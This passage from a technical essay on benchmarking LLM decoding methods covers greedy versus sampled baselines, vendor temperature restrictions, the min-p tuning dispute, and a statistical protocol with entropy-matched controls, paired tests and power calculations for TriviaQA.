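| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 tokens | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 tokens | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no such failures at any temperature. Looping is therefore a poor reason to reject greedy decoding for TriviaQA, where a prompt is a few dozen words and the answer is a name, but it is a good reason for long documents. If one response in seven never finishes, a new method can beat the greedy baseline by breaking loops, even if it corrects no factual errors.

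Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise and suggests testing whether a repetition penalty would also prevent loops. That penalty could change which token ranks first, as it may have done in the DeLTa study.

### What developers recommend and allow

Developers of some recent models recommend sampling at T = 1. For example, Alibaba recommends T = 1 with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 20 for general tasks in the reasoning mode of its open model Qwen3.6 (reproduced in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights*).

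Such advice is not always consistent. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that one Qwen3.6 model's page gives two different settings for reasoning tasks when the reasoning mode is off. Both use T = 1, but one uses top-p = 0.95 and top-k = 20, while the other uses top-p = 1 and top-k = 40. A paper that uses "the recommended settings" should therefore list them.

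Google has gone further and warned against low temperatures. A user's post on its developer forum, *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, quotes a notice in Google AI Studio saying that Gemini 3 works best at the default temperature of 1.0 and that lower values may affect its reasoning. The user disagrees and complains that at 1.0 the model makes many unrequested changes to code. This is one person's experience, and the notice includes no measurements either.

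Pan and colleagues' comparison partly tests such advice. They normally ran the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS models at T = 1, which they describe as part of the recommended settings, and lowering the temperature to 0 did not measurably reduce complete recall. But their questions had short factual answers, and they did not include Gemini in this comparison. Greedy decoding has more opportunity to get stuck in a long proof or a large programming task.

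Some commercial models do not allow greedy decoding. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset and that top-p must be at least 0.99. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that the sampling restrictions carry over from Claude Opus 5 and that users cannot turn off Fable 5's reasoning. The documentation for LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many companies' models, warns that any non-default temperature or top-p produces an error with Claude Fable 5.1.

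Other services accept the setting but ignore it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page states that the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p. Google tells developers to remove these settings from their requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests controlling the output by adjusting the amount of reasoning or requiring a format instead. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the settings are also silently ignored when users access Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter.

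When a service silently ignores the temperature setting, researchers may request T = 0, receive sampled answers and report them as greedy. Pan and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for all the models they reached through a company's interface, and Claude Sonnet 5 is one of the proprietary models in their main results. If they ran it through a service that ignores the setting, its score came from sampled answers. Their comparison of T = 0 with T = 1 is unaffected because it used only open models.

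### What a sampled baseline can show

The argument for a sampled baseline is that when a product samples at T = 1, a method that makes sampled answers more accurate helps its users. On this view, Delta's 7.84-point gain on TriviaQA is a real benefit for anyone running the same model at T = 1, whatever the greedy score is.

That is correct, but the comparison shows only what happens when the operator of that product adds the method and changes nothing else. It does not show that the method is better than lowering the temperature, which needs no second run of the model. An operator deciding whether to adopt Delta has both options and needs to know how they compare.

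By the same argument, the baseline should use the settings that products use. Huang and Chen sampled at T = 1 and mention no top-k or top-p limit, whereas the recommended settings for Qwen3.6 include both. These limits can greatly change the measured benefit. In the earlier long-tail example, the plausibility cut-off added 12.3 points to plain sampling, but it adds only 1 point if the unmodified model already uses the limits recommended for Qwen3.6.

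Restrictions on temperature do little to justify a sampled baseline for contrastive decoding. Delta and similar methods need the logits of every token, and anyone with access to those logits can also set the temperature. A customer who cannot set the temperature of Claude Fable 5 cannot run Delta on it either, while Anthropic could do both.

The restrictions do matter for methods that work from outside the model, such as rewording the prompt or asking the model to check its own answer. A customer who can't change the temperature can use these methods, so the right baseline for them is the default sampled output.

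Even this customer can roughly imitate a lower temperature by asking several times and keeping the most common answer. If each sample is right 70% of the time and all wrong samples agree, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. As with greedy decoding, this helps only when the right answer is the more probable one. At 30% per sample, the majority of five is right 16% of the time. The method also takes five runs and works only when answers are short enough to compare.

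Lowering the temperature is a poor alternative when the user wants variety. Someone who asks for ten story ideas does not want the same idea ten times, and a programmer who can test several solutions benefits from different attempts. A sampled baseline is appropriate for these uses, but accuracy alone is not enough to judge the method, because sharpening and the plausibility cut-off also make samples more alike. A method could therefore gain accuracy by reducing variety.

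When a model loops or reasons badly at T = 0, the operator cannot use greedy decoding but may be able to use a temperature below 1. For GLM 4.7 with the longest prompts, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 cut the share of unfinished responses from 2.59% to 0.34%. Such an operator would want a new method compared with sampling at T = 0.7 as well as T = 1.

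## What does a fair comparison look like?

Someone who wants a factual answer can turn sampling off, lower the temperature or add a plausibility cut-off, all with almost no extra computation. A new method is worth using only if it does better than these options. To show that it corrects the model's beliefs, researchers must also rule out these options as explanations for its gain. Each study described so far ran some of the necessary comparisons. The protocol below combines them to test a contrastive method such as Delta on TriviaQA, using an open model whose logits the researchers can read.

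### The arms and what each one rules out

An arm is one way of running the model over the whole question set. Every arm uses the same model, prompt, questions and scoring program, so only the decoding differs.

| Arm | How the model runs | Explanation of a gain that it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with and without the method | No random choice of tokens | The method only undoes random errors |
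| Temperature and top-p grid | Unmodified, T from 0.3 to 1, top-p from 0.9 to 1 | The baseline had poor settings |
| Cut-off only | Sampling with the cut-off and no subtraction | The cut-off produces the gain |
| Entropy-matched | Cut-off only, at the temperature that makes its average entropy equal the method's | The subtraction only sharpens |
| Matched noise | Cut-off, plus random changes to the logits as large as the method's | Any disturbance of that size would do as well |

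The method itself also runs under sampling, for comparison with the last four.

The cut-off-only arm must use the same b and temperature as the method and apply them in the same order, because applying the temperature before the cut-off changes which tokens pass.

For the noise arm, researchers draw random numbers with the same mean and spread as the method's changes to the logits. In image captioning, this kind of noise did no worse than the adjustments made by VCD and SID. A stricter version would shuffle the method's own changes among the tokens that pass the cut-off, which would keep their exact sizes and break only the link between each change and its token.

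The whole protocol should run twice, once with a document in the prompt and once without. Contrastive methods have done much better when the prompt contains the answer, and a single combined result would hide this difference.

### Matching the entropy

The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In the example about Australia's capital, it is 0.83 at T = 1 and 0.44 at T = 0.5. The entropy-matched arm tests whether a lower temperature would have given the same gain as the method.

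*Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), a study of fine-tuning, shows how to do the calculation. It compared a model trained with a new method to one trained with an earlier method. The new model scored higher on maths and programming, but its output was also less random. Its average entropy was 0.802 over about 281,000 tokens of text held out from training, against 0.938 for the earlier model. The researchers found that multiplying all of the earlier model's logits by 1.099, equivalent to a temperature of 0.91, would bring its average entropy down to 0.802.

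They then tested the rescaled model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its accuracy rose from 49.56% to 51.96%, while the new model scored 54.56%. Matching the entropy therefore closed 48% of the gap on maths and 45% on programming. Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gain is "not a byproduct of a sharper output distribution". That is right for about half of the gain, but an earlier model gets the other half from a small temperature change. Without this control, the whole gain would have been credited to the new training method.

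The same calculation works for a decoding method:

1. Let the unmodified model answer a few hundred questions from TriviaQA's training set greedily.
2. At every token of those answers, compute the method's probabilities and their entropy, and average over all tokens.
3. At the same points, take the unmodified model's logits for the tokens that pass the cut-off, multiply them by s, and compute the average entropy again.
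4. Adjust s until the two averages agree.
5. Run the unmodified model on the test questions with the cut-off and a temperature of 1/s.

Step 4 has only one solution, which is easy to find because the entropy falls steadily as s rises, at a rate of s times the variance of the logits. Both averages have to come from the same text, since some passages are more predictable than others. They should also be measured at the temperature used in the test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues matched the entropy of the unscaled output but tested at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8, where the match may have been less exact.

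Delta's banana example shows how the control can detect a gain that a lower temperature alone would produce. After the cut-off left only brown and yellow, Delta raised the probability of brown, the right answer, from 62.2% to 77.7%. When only two tokens remain, distributions with equal entropy give the top token the same probability, so the matched control (here at T = 0.4) also gives brown 77.7%.

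Now suppose yellow starts ahead, with a logit of 2.5 against 2.2 for brown. Delta reverses the order and gives brown 55.2%. The matched control has the same spread but keeps the original order, so yellow gets 55.2% and brown 44.8%. The 10.4-point difference in brown's probability comes entirely from re-ranking.

Answers contain many tokens, and a single temperature can match a method's sharpening only on average. A method that sharpens mainly where the model is uncertain could therefore beat the control by a small margin without correcting any beliefs. If the margin is small, researchers can group the tokens by the unmodified model's entropy and fit a temperature for each group.

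### Equal tuning and the dispute over min-p

A method with more settings to try has more chances to score well by luck. Suppose all settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high and the best of five about 1.2 points too high, while the score of a baseline with a single setting will have no upward bias.

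This was one of the charges in the dispute over min-p, the sampling method that uses the plausibility cut-off by itself. In June 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence Nguyen and colleagues had published for it. By Schaeffer's account, the project began when a doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to feel that all samplers were about the same and that selective presentation could make any of them look best.

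Schaeffer and colleagues found that, in the tests where a language model judged creative writing, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as plain temperature sampling. They also found selective reporting. The published table gave the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). A study with human raters had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of those collected.

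The claim that min-p scored higher than top-p in every setting of the human study was based on one statistical test that pooled all the settings. Schaeffer and colleagues split the data into 12 comparisons of min-p with top-p or plain sampling. They found that min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests.

Their largest experiment compared the samplers on GSM8K with the same amount of tuning for each. They ran several families of models at 31 temperatures, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. For each sampler, they drew the same number of configurations at random, kept the best score, and repeated this 150 times. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts were in a format meant only for Llama models. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, though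 min-p now did better than the other samplers on 2 of 12 models.

In the revised min-p paper, Nguyen and colleagues still make their main claim, that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. They defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. They also compare min-p and top-p on GSM8K, over 20 configurations each, and find that min-p gives a better trade-off between accuracy and variety. They concede that the two perform about equally at temperatures up to 0.5. They have added the higher score for top-p and the missing human ratings to their table.

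They also ran a second human study and say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, because min-p outscored the other samplers only in conditions where its own scores were lower than they were elsewhere.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare methods at a high temperature or at each method's best temperature. At T = 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.42% of the GSM8K problems with min-p and 0.68% with top-p, so min-p clearly holds up better at that temperature. But both methods score far higher at T = 0.7, where top-p is slightly ahead, so anyone free to choose the temperature would choose the lower one and see no advantage from min-p. People who want short factual answers can usually choose the temperature, so a test on TriviaQA should let every arm use its best one.

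Twelve configurations per arm would be enough for a first test:

| Arm | Temperatures | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | Top-p of 0.9, 0.95 or 1 |
| Cut-off only | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | b of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Contrastive method | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | a of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 |

Researchers should choose the best configuration of each arm on questions from the training set and run only that one on the test questions, so that a lucky choice cannot inflate the final score. Comparing these tuned arms shows which option a user should pick. The entropy-matched and noise arms instead help explain why the method works, so their settings come from the method and need no tuning.

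### Settings that differ by accident

Any repetition penalty should be the same in every arm, and preferably off. Its effect depends on the task. Song and colleagues varied it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where 1.0 means no penalty. GSM8K scores were best at 0.9, which encourages repetition, and fell as the penalty rose, presumably because a solution has to repeat the numbers in the problem. On AlpacaEval, a penalty of 1.2 helped slightly. The penalty hardly mattered on two benchmarks with short answers, so it may matter little on TriviaQA too. But using it in only some arms, as the DeLTa study did, leaves an avoidable doubt about whether it contributed to the measured difference.

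Token limits matter when a method changes the length of answers. If one arm adds an explanation and reaches the limit before giving the answer, it loses points for length. All arms need the same limit, and researchers should report how many answers reached it.

Library defaults are harder to notice. In Transformers, a widely used library for running open models, a settings file that comes with the model can turn sampling on unless the researcher's code turns it off. The file for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does this, with a temperature of 0.6 and top-p at 0.9. A researcher who forgets to specify greedy decoding will get sampled answers, and one who sets the temperature to 1 but doesn't change top-p will still be sampling with top-p at 0.9.

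Mistakes in the other direction happen too. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) noticed that Llama models running on vLLM, another such program, gave more repeatable answers than they should have, and suspected faulty settings.

Running each arm twice on a hundred questions catches most of these errors. Two greedy runs should match word for word, apart from rare differences from hardware rounding, while two sampled runs at T = 1 should differ noticeably. For Delta, the greedy runs also need the same random mask to match. The published report should list every setting, including those left at their defaults.

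Researchers should also check a sample of answers from each arm by hand, since exact match may reject more correct answers in one arm than in another.

### Methods that draw several samples

Some methods generate many answers and combine them, most simply by majority vote. If a contrastive method generates those answers, its benefit may be quite different from its benefit on single answers.

Wang gives a hypothetical example in which model A is right 60% of the time on every question and model B 90%. A vote over enough samples brings both models close to 100%, because the right answer is already A's most common one. Even in the worst case, where all of A's wrong samples give the same answer, voting raises its accuracy to 75% with 11 samples and 98% with 101. A method that only turns A into B therefore gives little benefit to a user who votes over enough samples.

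Sharpening can even do harm when a program can check the answers. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. B's average accuracy on a single attempt is five times as high, but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, A solves every question while B still solves only half.

A fair test of a vote over k contrastive answers compares it with greedy decoding, a plain vote over k ordinary samples, and a plain vote at equal compute. Delta runs the model twice for each token, so five Delta answers take about as much compute as ten ordinary ones and should be compared with a plain vote over ten. The voting test by O'Brien and Lewis comes close to equal compute because the weaker model they used for contrast was small and added little computation.

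Even a single Delta answer takes as much compute as two ordinary ones. A vote between two samples is useless, since there is no majority when they differ, but the user could put the same compute into a larger model or into letting the model reason first. For methods that lengthen the output, such as step-by-step prompting, comparing runs per token is not enough, so researchers should count all the tokens the model processes and generates.

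### Variation between questions and between draws

Two kinds of chance affect a sampled score. A different set of equally suitable questions would have given a different result, and so would a second run on the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates them. For N questions with K sampled answers each,

variance of the score = (V_questions + V_draws / K) / N

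V_questions is the variance across questions of the model's true chance of answering correctly. V_draws is the variance in whether a single answer to a fixed question is correct, averaged over questions. For a question with chance of success x, that variance is x × (1 − x). Extra draws per question reduce only the V_draws term, while extra questions reduce both terms.

Random sampling changes scores more on some benchmarks than on others. When Song and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct 128 times on GSM8K, the best and worst runs differed by 13.4 points. On the 4,000 short-answer questions of MixEval, 16 runs stayed within 0.9 points of each other.

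Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the draws agree, unless the lower temperature is itself the subject of study. Lowering it changes the score and can move the variation from draws to questions, where averaging over more draws cannot remove it. For example, if a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, greedy decoding turns each chance into 0 or 100%, and V_questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Greedy decoding is justified in this protocol because it is part of what is being studied, but not as a way to get smaller error bars.

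A comparison of two arms should use the difference on each question. Hard questions are hard for both arms, and most of that shared difficulty cancels. The formula for the difference between arms A and B is

variance of the difference = (D + (V_A + V_B) / K) / N

where D is the variance, across questions, of the true difference between the arms, and V_A and V_B are their draw variances. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs

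N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + (V_A + V_B) / K) / δ²

Take 1,000 questions and a difference of 2 points, so δ = 0.02. Rearranging the formula gives

D + (V_A + V_B) / K ≤ 0.051

Suppose each arm's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Then V_A and V_B are both 1/6, and D is (1 − r)/6, where r is the correlation between the two arms' chances across questions. (Miller's worked example uses a D of 1/9 for r = 0.5, but his formula gives 1/12.) The number of draws needed depends heavily on r:

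| Correlation between the arms | Draws per question in each arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.7 | 347 |
| 0.8 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 |

Two ways of running the same model should be highly correlated, so about 10 draws is a reasonable plan. Wang found that real benchmarks have more very easy or very hard questions than an even spread implies. His fitted curve for a model with 50% accuracy also leads to 10 draws at a correlation of 0.9. With one draw instead of ten, the smallest reliably detectable difference on the 1,000 questions would be 5.2 points under the even spread.

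TriviaQA has far more than 1,000 questions, and using more of them is better than repeating draws. Ten draws on each of 1,000 questions give 10,000 answers per arm and, at a correlation of 0.9, a standard error of 0.71 points for the difference. One draw on each of 10,000 questions gives the same number of answers and a standard error of 0.59 points. With one draw on each of the 17,944 validation questions, an evaluation would reliably detect a difference of 1.2 points.

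### Paired intervals and McNemar's test

For sampled arms, the paired bootstrap turns the per-question differences into an interval. The researcher averages the K draws for each question in each arm and subtracts one average from the other. A program then picks N questions at random from the N available, allowing repeats, and computes their mean difference. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval. The program must pick whole questions and keep both arms' results together. Treating ten answers to one question as ten independent questions would make the interval too narrow.

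The same problem occurs on SQuAD, where several questions share a passage, so the program should pick whole passages. On one reading test with this structure, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

For two greedy arms, each question has one right or wrong answer per arm, and McNemar's test is enough. It ignores the questions on which the arms agree. If only arm A is right on n_A questions and only arm B on n_B, then

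z = (n_A − n_B) / √(n_A + n_B)

and a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose arm A is 2 points ahead on 1,000 questions. If that comes from 35 questions that only A gets right and 15 that only B gets right, z is 2.8, which is strong evidence. If the counts are 110 and 90, z is 1.4, and chance could easily explain the lead. The two overall scores are the same in both cases, so a paper that reports only overall scores leaves readers unable to tell them apart.

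By this test, Delta's loss of 26 answers on TriviaQA under greedy decoding would be significant if the two arms disagreed on fewer than 176 questions, and could be due to chance if they disagreed on more.

Wang shows that the bootstrap and the sign test lead to nearly the same conclusion. For right-or-wrong answers, the sign test is the same as McNemar's test. The choice of test matters less than pairing results by question. On HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, pairing and averaging over draws together reduce the smallest significant difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

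With this many arms, some differences will look significant by chance. Researchers should name the main comparisons in advance, such as the method against greedy decoding and against the cut-off-only arm, and correct the other comparisons for multiple testing. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such analyses, applied a correction to a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

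Showing that two arms are equal takes a different test, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. The researcher must first decide what difference is too small to matter, say 1 point, and call the arms equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design with such limits, along with two checks that would suit this protocol. One compares a model with itself, which should show no difference. The other includes a change with a known effect, which the test should detect. On TriviaQA, two runs of the same sampled arm could serve as the first check and a switch from T = 1 to T = 0.5 as the second.

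### From results to conclusions

In the table below, "equal" means equivalent within the limit set in advance, and "gain" means a significant improvement over the unmodified model under the same decoding rule.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Gain under sampling, none under greedy, equal to the cut-off-only control | The cut-off produces the gain, and the subtraction adds nothing |
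| Gain under sampling, none under greedy, better than the cut-off alone but equal to the entropy-matched control | The subtraction helps only by sharpening, and a lower temperature would do the same |
| Gain under sampling, none under greedy, better than the entropy-matched and noise controls | The method probably improves the order of tokens below the top one, which helps only users who need to sample |
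| Gain under sampling, but equal to the noise control | The impaired run adds no useful information about which tokens are right |
| Gain at T = 1, but a lower score than the best setting in the temperature and top-p grid | A user free to choose the settings should use that setting instead |
| Gain under greedy, and a better score than every tuned baseline | The method corrects some of the model's first choices, provided that a check by hand finds fewer false statements and not just better wording or more refusals |
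| Gain under greedy with a document, none without | The method makes the model follow the document more closely but does not improve its recall |
| Gain on single answers, none over a plain vote at equal compute | The method is useful only where voting is impractical |
| An interval that includes zero but extends beyond the limit | The test is too small to decide, and more questions are needed |
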